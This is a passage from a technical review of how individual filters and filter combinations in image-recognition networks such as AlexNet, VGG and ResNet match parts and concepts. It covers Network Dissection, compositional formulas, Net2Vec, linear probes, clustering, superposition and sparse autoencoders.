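At first sight, 194 interpretable filters out of 256, or 76%, is hard to square with the 7% per class that Gonzalez-Garcia's annotators matched to a part. But the two studies counted different things:

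| | Bau and colleagues | Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlexNet trained on scenes | AlexNet trained on objects, then boxes |
| Images shown | 15 top patches from any image | 10 top images of one class |
| Question | Does this phrase fit most patches? | Do at least 7 of 10 show the same thing? |
| Filters matching any concept | 76% | 20% per class |
| Filters matching a part | 6% | 7% per class |

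Much of the gap comes from comparing all concepts with parts alone. Only 16 of the 194 filters are part filters, or 6% of the layer. (The closeness of 6% and 7% means little, because the 7% is an average for one class.)

A gap remains between 76% and 20% for concepts of any kind. The choice of images probably explains most of it, since a filter that clearly detects table lamps would match nothing in ten pictures of cats. The networks also differ, so the published figures can't show exactly how much each difference contributes.

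The studies also seem to disagree about scenes. Bau and colleagues found more distinct detectors in networks trained on scenes than on objects, but the scene network in the study of parts scored five points lower than the plain object classifier. Again, this is mostly because the studies counted different things. Network Dissection counts every type of concept, and most of the detectors in the scene network are for whole objects. Objects make up scenes roughly as parts make up objects, so each network may have learned the detectors its task needs. Broden may also favour scene networks, because much of it comes from ADE, a collection of labelled scenes.

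The most direct check would be to compare the 34 parts that passed the AP test with the number of part detectors in the same AlexNet trained on objects and on scenes. Both versions of the study show the detector counts in charts without giving the numbers in the text, so there is no exact figure for this comparison.

Zhou and colleagues do provide other evidence that what filters detect depends on the training task. When they took an AlexNet trained on objects and trained it further on scenes, 117 of its 256 layer-5 filters changed label and 139 kept theirs. Two filters that had detected dogs began to detect horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral". When they trained a scene network further on objects, several filters became dog detectors, which fits the many dogs in ImageNet.

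However, a network can learn to detect a part without being trained on object names. Bau and colleagues found detectors for people's heads in two AlexNets trained without any human labels, one to reassemble scrambled images and the other to add colour to black-and-white ones. Such networks had few object detectors overall, though.

### Are single filters special?

Calling something a "wheel filter" assumes that the single filter is the right thing to look at. The layer above never uses a filter alone. It takes weighted sums of many filters, so wheel information could just as well be spread over the whole layer. Each set of weights defines what researchers call a direction:

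w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₅₆a₂₅₆

where a₁ to a₂₅₆ are the activations of the filters. A single filter is the direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random weighted combinations of units. For each, they looked at the images that gave the highest values, first with handwritten digits and then with photographs in an AlexNet. In both cases, the images seemed to have something in common. They concluded that there was "no distinction" between single units and random combinations. If so, finding a filter whose top images all show wheels would be little evidence that single filters are special, because the top images for a random combination would also share something.

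They judged this by eye from top images alone, and acknowledged that such an analysis doesn't explain what happens on other images. Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with Network Dissection. They rotated the whole of layer 5, which means replacing the 256 filters with 256 mixtures of them without losing any information. With two filters, A and B, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (B − A)/√2

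Suppose filter A responds to wheels and filter B to legs. Rotating the pair gives C = (A + B)/√2, which responds to both, and D = (B − A)/√2, which is high for legs and negative for wheels. The rotation loses no information, because A = (C − D)/√2 and B = (C + D)/√2. In a layer with 256 filters, each mixture combines all of them. If the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's classifications are exactly the same as before.

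The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original. If random directions were as meaningful as single filters, it should have matched about as many. The number of detectors fell steadily as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on scenes and one trained on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both. It fell further in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

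To check that the network can still use the rotated layer, they also froze the lower layers of a scene network and retrained the layers above. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original filters and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A layer's usefulness for classification therefore depends very little on whether its individual filters match anything people can name.

One of their examples suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference. The top patches for a mixture that matched heads looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single filter's.

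The rotation test is good evidence that individual filters line up with nameable concepts much better than random directions do. It doesn't show that the filters are good detectors, because filters in both the original and the rotated layer only had to pass an IoU of 0.04. A fall from 50 barely passing filters to 10 would also be an 80% drop.

The rotation test also doesn't show that single filters are the best directions, because it compares them only with random mixtures of the 256 filters. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that dimensionality reduction, which finds the main patterns of variation in the activations, can often find directions that encode a single feature. A well-chosen mixture could therefore detect wheels better than any single filter, even if almost all random mixtures do worse.

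The advantage of single filters also seems to depend on ReLU, which acts on each filter separately and sets negative activations to zero. Reordering the filters or multiplying each by a positive number has the same effect before ReLU as after it, but rotating them doesn't, so ReLU affects single filters differently from mixtures. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation test on a ResNet-50 and on two networks without ReLU at the point they measured. In those two networks, rotation did not reduce the share of directions that matched a concept. AlexNet and VGG-16 apply ReLU to their convolutional layers, so the original result is relevant to them, but it may not hold for newer designs.

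### Describing one filter with several labels

Network Dissection gives each filter a single label, which poorly describes a filter that fires on both wheels and legs. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search instead for a formula, such as "wheel OR leg". The genetic algorithm had the reverse task of combining filters to match one part.

They build formulas from labels with AND, OR and NOT, and score each by its IoU with the filter's top 0.5% of activations. There are too many formulas to try them all. With 1,105 labels, there are about 12 billion formulas with three different labels joined by AND, OR or AND NOT. They therefore use beam search:

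1. Score every single label and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other label, which gives about 33,000 formulas, and score them.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and extend those, until they reach the maximum length.

Suppose a filter marks 100 pixels, of which 50 are on wheels and 40 on legs, and the images contain 200 pixels of each. "Wheel" alone has an IoU of 50/250, or 0.20. "Wheel OR leg" matches 90 of the marked pixels and has an IoU of 90/410, or 0.22, so the search ranks it higher.

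Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten. One filter that Network Dissection labels "bullring" fires on sports grounds in general, such as tennis courts and baseball fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

They then inspected 128 filters by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. Some of the meaningful combinations had formulas that looked like nonsense. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a filter that apparently detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. The AlexNet filter that fired on car wheels, cow legs and cat paws might be a similar case. A formula would list the three parts, but someone would still have to look at the images to decide whether the parts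 have anything in common.

### Do longer formulas explain more, or only fit better?

Raising the maximum formula length can't lower the best IoU, since the shorter formulas remain available. La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit on length, the highest possible IoU would approach 1. The formula would then be little more than a list of the places where the filter fired.

A low score is also easy to raise. Adding a label with OR helps whenever the ratio of newly matched pixels to newly added unmatched pixels is higher than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.059, one matched pixel for every 16 unmatched ones is enough. Suppose the filter in the example also marks 5 of the 10 pixels labelled "plate". Adding "plate" raises the IoU from 0.22 to 0.23, even if the filter marks those 5 pixels by coincidence. Completely unrelated labels usually won't help, but with over a thousand to choose from,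 the search can find some that do.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, measured how strongly IoU favours longer formulas. On four scene networks, formulas of up to three labels had a higher IoU than single labels for practically every filter. Their alternative measure, detection accuracy, is the share of images matching the description in which the filter fires somewhere on the described region. The longer formula scored higher on this measure for only 43% of the ResNet-18 filters and 61% of the AlexNet filters.

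So for many filters, the extra labels improved the overlap but described things the filters detect less consistently. Detection accuracy is biased too, because it counts any overlap, however small, as a detection and ignores false alarms. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose the formulas, 86% of the ResNet-18 filters got a single label, and the scores were less closely related to the network's accuracy than before.

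Using a formula to predict something new is a better test. Mu and Andreas found a filter described as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" that contributed to the class "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", as the formula implies, and several other networks made the same mistake. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", because a filter for clean rooms also responded to igloos, though this did not work on the other networks. Mu and Andreas chose these examples, but a formula that fitted the labels by luck would be unlikely to predict the results.

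Mu and Andreas also take the variety of the formulas as a sign that filters are specialised. The share of concepts found that belonged to only one filter was 42% with single labels and 97% with three. This is weak evidence, because with 12 billion formulas available, two filters that do almost the same thing could easily get different ones. Running the same search on a randomly rotated layer, and scoring the formulas on images not used to choose them, would show how much of the improvement is due to the flexibility of the formulas.

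Parts of a formula can also be untested. La Rosa and Gilpin give the example of "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so the exception applies only to flowers, although the formula seems to apply it to both. Beam search can produce such formulas because it can't go back and attach the exception to the right label.

### Changing the labels or the activations

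Using only the strongest 0.5% of activations is an arbitrary choice. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide each filter's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and find a formula for each. Later results from this method show that comparing IoU values can be misleading. For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU was 0.22 in the weakest range and only 0.07 in the strongest. But in the weakest range, the search often returns nearly the same uninformative formula for different filters, with labels such as "building".

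Those results come from La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, which also gives a more informative measure for the strongest activations. On average, the best formula of up to three labels covered only 18% of the area where a filter fired most strongly, and those activations covered 14% of the area that the formula described.

The same study replaces human outlines with ones drawn by a segmentation model, which can outline anything a user names, such as door handles. For a network that identifies bird species, the model outlined parts of birds as well as species, colours and shapes, and one filter matched both particular species and particular parts. For the strongest activations, however, the concepts in the formulas agreed with those from human outlines only 56% of the time. Some disagreements were trivial, such as "CD player" against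 "video player", but others involved different things.

A filter can also overlap well with a label only because the test images contain nothing closer to what it learned to match. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested the bird network on ordinary scenes, one filter matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.33, about as high as the best examples in the original Network Dissection paper. They treat the match as an artefact, since pool tables are irrelevant to telling birds apart.

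## Weighting filters instead of selecting them

The genetic search could only include a filter or leave it out, but the next layer of a network takes weighted sums of filter outputs, with positive or negative weights. Researchers can also use a weighted sum to look for a part or an object, by fitting one weight per filter to labelled images. They call the fitted sum a linear probe.

### How many filters does an object need?

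In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) fitted such weights for whole objects rather than parts. They wanted to know whether AlexNet has "grandmother cells", neuroscientists' term for cells that respond only to something very specific, such as a grandmother's face. They scored filters by average precision (AP) because the images that activate a filter most strongly don't show how it responds to other images.

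They first tested single filters. For each labelled object box in PASCAL VOC 2007, they recorded each layer-5 filter's highest activation, then measured how well that value alone separated one class from the rest. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a filter that separated them well.

They then trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 numbers and ranked the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign. Finally, they trained new classifiers on the top filter alone, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on. The table gives the number of filters needed to reach 50% and 90% of the AP of the full set, for a plain classifier and for the same network after further training on object boxes:

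| Class | 50%, plain | 50%, box-trained | 90%, plain | 90%, box-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 1 | 35 | 30 |
| Cat | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Horse | 10 | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Cow | 15 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 15 | 100 | 80 |

In the box-trained network, 11 of the 20 classes needed 30 to 40 filters to reach 90%. The counts are coarse, since an entry of 80 only means that 50 filters were too few and 80 were enough. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the network has a few filters resembling grandmother cells, but that most classes depend on many filters together.

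In the plain classifier, seven classes reached 50% with three filters or fewer: people, cats, dogs, bicycles, motorbikes, cars and television screens. Except for the screens, these are the classes whose heads or wheels had single-filter scores that were hard to attribute to the crop. The filter that picks out people may be a head filter, and the one that picks out bicycles may be a wheel filter. This is a guess, because the study didn't compare its filters with labelled parts.

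The figure of 30 to 40 is weak evidence of how many filters a part needs. A detector for horses' legs has fewer distinct things to find than a classifier for horses, which can draw on filters for legs, heads and manes.

Ranking filters by weight also doesn't necessarily give the smallest set that would work. If one filter's activations are typically ten times larger than another's, a weight a tenth as large has the same effect. Two near-identical wheel filters may also split the weight between them, so both rank lower than either would alone. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a related problem in language models, where methods that force most weights to zero select arbitrarily among correlated features. The set of filters such a method selects is therefore not unique, just as different runs of the genetic search selected different numbers of filters for car wheels.

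### Net2Vec

Fong and Vedaldi introduced Net2Vec in 2018 and gave further results in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*. The method learns a set of weights for each concept in Broden, including parts, and uses them to mark the concept's pixels. At each pixel it computes

M = σ(w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₂₅₆t₂₅₆), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here tₖ is the thresholded activation of filter k, which is zero unless the activation is in that filter's top 0.5%, as in Network Dissection. The function σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The pixel counts as part of the concept if M is above 0.5, that is, when the sum is positive.

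Using a single filter is the special case where one weight is positive and the others are zero. The marked pixels are then those where that filter passes its threshold.

A negative weight lets one filter cancel another. Suppose filter A fires on wheels and paws, filter B fires on fur, and t is 1 wherever a filter fires. With weights of 1 for A and −2 for B, the sum on a wheel is 1 and M is 0.73, so the method marks the pixel. On a paw, both filters fire, the sum is −1 and M is 0.27, so the method leaves the pixel out. In the genetic search, adding a filter like B to a set of wheel filters could only add false positives.

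Net2Vec learns the weights by gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce the error over all pixels. Most parts are small, so a detector that marked nothing would be right on almost every pixel. The method therefore counts errors on the concept's pixels more heavily. If wheels cover 1% of the pixels, an error on a wheel pixel counts 99 times as much as an error elsewhere. The score is the IoU over a set of held-out images, computed as in Network Dissection.

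A second version predicts only whether a concept is present in an image. It averages each feature map over the whole image before weighting it. Random guessing would be right half the time.

### Learned weights against the best single filter

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, learned weighted combinations of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of 682 concepts in segmentation (marking pixels) and 88.1% of 1,189 concepts in classification. The largest gains were about 0.4 in IoU for segmentation and 50 percentage points in accuracy for classification.

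These wins over single filters are better evidence than those of the genetic search, which was very unlikely to do worse than a single filter because it chose and scored its sets on the same images. The weighted combinations were scored on held-out images, where they could do worse, and they did so for about 165 concepts in segmentation.

Fong and Vedaldi traced the failures to two causes. In classification, most of the concepts that failed had fewer than 100 training examples, so the weights overfitted to the training images. In segmentation, most of the concepts that failed were tiny, covering around 1% of an image on average. Layer 5 has only 13 by 13 positions, so such a concept fills about two of them, and the heavy weighting of its few pixels makes training unstable.

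The best single filter for a concept often has an IoU of zero on an image that contains the concept. This is partly because few positions pass the filter's threshold, and those are concentrated in the images where it responds most strongly. The best dog filter therefore marks no pixels in many pictures of dogs, even if it responds weakly to the dog. A combination of filters has an IoU of zero less often because different filters pass their thresholds on different dogs.

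So part of the improvement is almost automatic, because eight filters can mark up to 4% of all positions while one can mark only 0.5%, and marking more positions helps with any large object. The comparison would be fairer if the single filter could use a lower threshold.

But the threshold doesn't explain everything. For the concept "train", the best single filter was number 96, but none of the 26 images that activated it most showed a train. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked images by the weighted combination, most of the top images showed trains or things that looked like trains, including some buses and a washing machine.

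Another filter, number 66, overlapped about equally with horses, sheep and cows (IoUs of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.20) and seemed to respond to the torso of a grazing animal. It can't tell the three animals apart by itself, but it can help detect each of them when combined with other filters.

### Does a part need about eight filters?

To see how many filters matter, Net2Vec first learns weights for the whole layer. It then keeps only the filters with the largest weights and learns new weights for those. For parts, the average segmentation score peaked at about eight filters and fell when more were used.

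The score could fall even if the ninth filter contains information about the part. Training could set the filter's weight to zero, so with perfect training an extra filter would never lower the score on the training images. A lower score on held-out images suggests that the extra weights fitted chance patterns in the training set, or that gradient descent didn't find good weights. With more training examples, the score might peak at a larger number of filters.

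The scores for parts were also very low. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, noted that Net2Vec's average IoU for parts was below 0.05, and got similar results when repeating the method. A mask that marks every pixel of every image can score that high. If arms cover 4% of the pixels, for example, its IoU for arms is 0.04. Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 is harder to reach this way because each filter can mark so few positions. Fong and Vedaldi used a stricter threshold of 0.20 when counting the concepts that combinations detect.

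Schwalbe obtained considerably better results for legs, arms, feet, hands and eyes by changing how the weights were learned, without changing the networks. She used a different optimiser, batches of 8 images instead of 64, a learning rate ten times higher, and a loss that directly rewards overlap between the predicted and true regions. The low scores for parts were therefore partly due to how the weights had been trained. Schwalbe didn't vary the number of filters, so her results don't show whether better training would move the peak away from eight filters.

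The genetic search chose an average of 18.8 filters per part in layer 5, more than twice as many. The two methods differ in several ways that make the numbers hard to compare:

| | Genetic search | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Role of a filter | In or out | Any weight |
| Can a filter count against the part? | No | Yes |
| What is scored | Boxes | Pixels |
| Images used for the score | Those used to choose the filters | Held-out images |

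Net2Vec's scoring on held-out images probably matters most, because a filter that helps on the training images only by coincidence lowers that score. The 18.8 is the average size of sets chosen with nothing to limit their size, while eight is the point where adding filters began to lower the score on held-out images. Neither figure is the number of filters the network uses to represent a part.

The genetic search's average also comes from numbers of filters chosen separately for each part, whereas eight is where a curve averaged over all parts peaks. Individual parts could peak much earlier or later. In Fong and Vedaldi's curves for whole objects, scores for aeroplanes and sofas improved as filters were added, while scores for birds and cows peaked early and then dropped slightly.

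Net2Vec also improves on the earlier test by using the same weights at every position, so it can't learn that a torso is usually in the middle of the picture, as the box regressors could.

The method's main limitation is that it uses one set of weights for every appearance of a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN*, learned a separate set for each image and clustered the sets. The sets for one concept often formed several groups, such as near and distant cars, and the groups for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. According to their analysis, a single set of weights trained on as few as 50 to 100 images averages out the smaller groups.

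If parts split in the same way, a detector with one set of weights could miss a rare appearance, such as a wheel seen almost edge-on. Size may be less of a problem, since Schwalbe found that weights learned from people of all sizes worked about as well for body parts as weights learned separately for each size. This is some evidence against the idea that a part needs several filters because it appears at several sizes, though the genetic search tested wheels and animal parts as well as people.

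### What a good read-out shows

If a weighted sum finds wheels in new images, the layer contains information about where the wheels are, in a form that the next layer could use, since that layer also computes weighted sums. This is the main argument for linear probes, and it is a good one, especially when each concept has only 256 weights and the training images have many thousands of labelled pixels.

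The main objection is that the information may concern something that usually accompanies the wheel, such as the road below it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that a probe's score includes the contribution of any concepts correlated with the target. It also distinguishes information that a probe can read out from information that the network uses. According to earlier research cited in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, probes can score well even on control tasks with random labels, where the success comes from fitting the probe rather than from what the network has learned.

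Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies on correlated cues. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained one probe for each of 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings. Each probe's training set had 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The probes had a separate weight for each filter at each position, so each had far more weights than training images, and all of them separated their training images perfectly.

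They then collected images without the object that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary images without the object, so its training data included no labelled examples of the object itself. When they tested whether each probe could detect the real object, the first was right 81% of the time and the second 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

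A car probe can therefore be nearly as accurate as usual even if no cars were visible in its training images. The two probes also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.44 for "sink" and "toilet". Images generated to activate the first car probe contained plants and stretches of road.

The similarity between the weights is partly expected, because the false alarms came from the first probe and so inevitably share whatever it responds to. Some of what they share may belong to the concept, since a truck mistaken for a car has real wheels. The 74% accuracy is more informative because it directly measures how well a probe can do without examples of its target.

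In another test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random image that didn't contain the object. They compared ordinary probes, which learn only whether the object is present, with segmentation probes, which learn from its outline as Net2Vec does. They also measured how much of the positive evidence for the object came from inside its outline:

| Probe | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Evidence inside the outline |
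|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Segmentation, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

The ordinary probes lost nearly all their advantage over guessing. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which could explain some of the loss. But the first segmentation probe kept about two thirds of its smaller advantage on the same images, so most of the ordinary probes' accuracy seems to come from the background.

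The probe in the last row is closest to Net2Vec. It had the best accuracy on new backgrounds, but 60.7% is still poor, and more than three quarters of its positive evidence came from outside the object. Learning from outlines reduces reliance on context but doesn't remove it. However, each probe had only 100 training images, and accuracy improved with more.

New backgrounds wouldn't settle the question for parts, because the rest of the car, the cue most closely correlated with a wheel, would still be in the picture. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped the Net2Vec segmentation weights of all 682 concepts into 50 clusters, "ear", "tail" and "muzzle" fell into the same cluster as "dog", "cat", "horse" and "fur". The ear detector evidently relies on many of the same filters as the whole-animal detectors. That could be because those filters respond to ears and other animal parts, or because the ear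 detector mostly recognises animals.

Such substitution happens with parts in networks trained to name the features of birds. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) limited each feature's score to a small patch of the photograph to see which patch produced it. Scores for body, wing and tail features often came from the head. In another widely used type of model, without this limit, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the score.

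Their training labels encouraged this because every photograph of a species had the same labels. A network that recognised the species from its head could therefore predict the wing colour correctly without using the wing. Net2Vec learns from outlines drawn on each image, which makes this shortcut harder, but a low-resolution detector could still use the head to estimate roughly where the ears are.

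## Learning filter combinations without part labels

The genetic search and Net2Vec both used part labels to build their detectors, so the detectors may reflect the search more than the network. A layer carries a lot of information about edges, textures and shapes. A search that is given the locations of wheels may find a mixture of filters that detects them, even if the network does not represent wheels as a distinct thing. This explanation becomes less plausible if a method that uses no part labels also produces combinations that match wheels and heads, because the grouping must then come from the activations.

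Researchers usually still use part labels at the end, to pick the combination that best fits each part. The more combinations they have to choose from, the better the best one will look, so a fair comparison with single filters has to account for the number of candidates.

### Clustering the activations of a layer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, looked for parts of cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains in a plain VGG-16 classifier. They used the feature maps after the fourth pooling step, treating the 512 activations at each position, one per filter, as a single point. They scaled each point to length 1 and clustered the points from many photographs of one class using k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the points, then repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre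 and moves each centre to the average of its points. After merging similar clusters, they had between 176 clusters (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes).

A cluster works as a detector by measuring how close the activations at a position are to its centre. If f is the list of scaled activations and c is the centre, the squared distance is

‖f − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2(c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₁₂f₅₁₂)

Only the sum in brackets changes between positions, so ranking positions by distance is the same as ranking them by that sum. Each cluster is therefore a weighted combination of filters, like the combinations fitted with part labels, except that k-means found the weights without labels. The weights can't be negative, because the activations aren't. But a filter with zero weight in the cluster still lowers the score when it fires, because scaling the list of activations to length 1 then shrinks all the others.

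Wang and colleagues tested the clusters on photographs not used to form them. The labels were keypoints, which are single labelled positions such as the centre of a wheel. A detection counted as correct if it was within about 56 pixels of the keypoint, in crops whose shorter side was 224 pixels. For each keypoint, they reported the AP of the best cluster, the best single filter, and a linear classifier trained on the keypoint labels:

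| Keypoint | Best filter | Best cluster | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car wheel | 86 | 92 | 97 |
| Car windscreen | 44 | 51 | 65 |
| Car rear window | 30 | 27 | 37 |
| Car headlight | 38 | 41 | 76 |
| Car rear light | 19 | 36 | 45 |
| Mean of 7 car keypoints | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Motorbike wheel | 60 | 75 | 77 |
| Motorbike seat | 22 | 25 | 60 |
| Mean of 4 motorbike keypoints | 35 | 45 | 56 |

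The single filter's AP of 86 for car wheels is much higher than the 35.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found in AlexNet, but both the networks and the scoring rules differ. In this test, a detector doesn't have to predict a box, and it can miss the wheel's centre by up to a quarter of the crop's shorter side.

Keypoints cover only a few spots on each object, so Wang and colleagues also labelled parts more densely in roughly 10,000 photographs, with 35 parts for cars and 17 for aeroplanes. The best clusters again beat the best filters on average, by 53 to 36 for cars, 37 to 28 for aeroplanes, 83 to 75 for bicycles, 67 to 53 for motorbikes and 53 to 43 for buses. However, Wang and colleagues defined each part as one visual pattern, often from one viewpoint, and the list includes "front bumper and ground". These labels match what a cluster can capture more closely than the parts people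 normally name do, so the keypoints are the better test.

The number of candidates can't explain the clusters' advantage. For cars, the labels were used to pick the best of 176 clusters, compared with the best of 512 filters. With only 64 clusters, the average for the car keypoints was still 40, two points higher than with the filters, and with 512 clusters it was 48.

Wang and colleagues also gave the clusters an advantage by forming them separately for each class. A car cluster only has to separate one patch of a car from another, while the network uses the same filters for all 1,000 classes. Clusters formed from all the classes together might do worse.

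### Clusters that cover several parts

Many clusters don't correspond to a single part. Wang and colleagues matched each cluster to the set of up to four parts that it detected best, and the APs rose considerably. For most clusters, the best set had one, two or three parts, and the parts in a set usually looked alike. For example, one cluster responded to both the side windows and the front window of a vehicle. Some of the rise is automatic, because the researchers used the labels to choose the best set after the fact, but the examples look convincing.

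Other clusters matched background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains, and a few matched nothing obvious. Sometimes several clusters matched the same part, typically different areas of it. Many clusters were also specific to a viewpoint. When the researchers sorted the cars by viewpoint and scored each keypoint only from its best viewpoint, the average score rose from 45 to 67 for clusters and from 38 to 58 for filters.

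So the activations form groups that correspond to parts, even without part labels. This makes it harder to argue that a label-guided search produces part detectors when the layer has no such structure. But the groups consist of patches that look alike, and they only sometimes match the parts that people name.

### More features than filters

A cluster that responds to two kinds of window makes visual sense, but a polysemantic filter, such as the AlexNet filter that fired on wheels, legs and paws, is harder to explain. One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons. A feature is anything the network represents, such as "wheel" or "striped". Under superposition, each feature has its own combination of filters, and different combinations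 share some filters.

Suppose a layer has only two filters but has to represent three features:

| Feature at a position | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| Leg | 0 | 1 |
| Ear | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Filter A fires on wheels and ears, and filter B fires on legs and ears, so both are polysemantic. The next layer can still distinguish the three features, because A − B is above zero only for a wheel, B − A is above zero only for a leg, and A + B is above 1.2 only for an ear.

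This fails when a wheel and a leg occur at the same position, because their activations add up to 1 for each filter, which looks like a strong ear. Storing extra features this way therefore works best if the features rarely occur together. Such adding is the older meaning of "superposition". *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) cites Smolensky's 1990 definition, in which the representation of several things together is the sum of their separate representations.

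Rotating the layer, as in the Network Dissection test, would not give each feature its own detector. Rotation can turn two filters into two different mixtures of them, but three features would still have to share those two mixtures. If real layers work like this, no set of 256 detectors could give every feature its own, and researchers have to look for more combinations than there are filters.

A feature or object can be spread over several filters without superposition. An article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes superposition from composition, in which independent features together describe an object. For example, a filter for "red" and a filter for "wheel" can together represent a red wheel while each filter still has one meaning.

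### Splitting a mixed filter in two

If a filter responds to two unrelated things, different filters in the layer below may activate it in each case. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to split filters in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

The first step was to find filters that matter to at least two classes. A filter mattered to a class if it accounted for more than 3% of the class score in at least 75% of that class's training images. Its estimated contribution was its activation multiplied by the gradient, which measures how much the score would change with a small change in the activation.

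A filter can matter to two breeds of dog simply because both have the same ears. To rule out such cases, Hesse and colleagues calculated how much each filter in the layer below contributed to the filter's activation, averaged over the images of each class. They counted the filter as polysemantic if the cosine similarity between the two classes' lists of contributions was below 0.5.

They then replaced the filter with three copies:

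1. One copy loses the inputs that contribute mainly for the second class.
2. Another loses the inputs that contribute mainly for the first class.
3. The last copy keeps only the inputs that don't belong mainly to either class, and the network subtracts its output from the sum of the other two.

The subtraction keeps the shared inputs from being counted twice. Suppose the two classes are "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and on a picture of a clock the filter receives 3 from its clock inputs, 1 from shared inputs and nothing from its cauliflower inputs, for an original activation of 4. The clock copy has 4, the cauliflower copy has 1 and the shared copy has 1, so the network gets 4 + 1 − 1 = 4, and its output is unchanged.

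In the paper's example, filter 1660 mattered to both clocks and cauliflowers, and its two lists had a similarity of 0.47, just under the limit. After the split, one copy responded to clocks about as strongly as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers, and the other did the reverse.

Hesse and colleagues scored all the qualifying filters on validation images that they had not used for the splitting. The two copies averaged 114% and 125% of the original filter's activation on images of their own classes, and −9% and −21% on images of the other copy's class. They don't report how many of the layer's 2,048 filters qualified, so these averages don't show how common such mixing is.

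The result shows that the inputs can be separated cleanly and that the separation holds for new images. It is weaker evidence that the original filter detected two different things, because the two sets of inputs might, for example, pick up the same shape in two different materials. The study also didn't use part labels. "Cauliflower" is a class, so the score doesn't show which part of the cauliflower the copy responds to. Comparing inputs would still be a useful test for the wheel, leg and paw filter. If the same layer-4 filters drive it in all three cases, it probably responds to something that wheels, legs and paws have in common.

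### Sparse autoencoders

Splitting filters one at a time only works for mixtures that a researcher has already found. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a new, larger set of features for the whole layer. It is a small network trained on the layer's activations, without labels. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activations a₁ to aₙ into features:

zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ₁a₁ + wⱼ₂a₂ + … + wⱼₙaₙ + bⱼ)

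Each feature is a weighted combination of the layer's outputs, with negative results set to zero. The second half, the decoder, approximates the original activations using weighted sums of the features. Training reduces the approximation error while keeping most features at zero, either by penalising active features or by keeping only the K largest. A layer with 512 outputs might get 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

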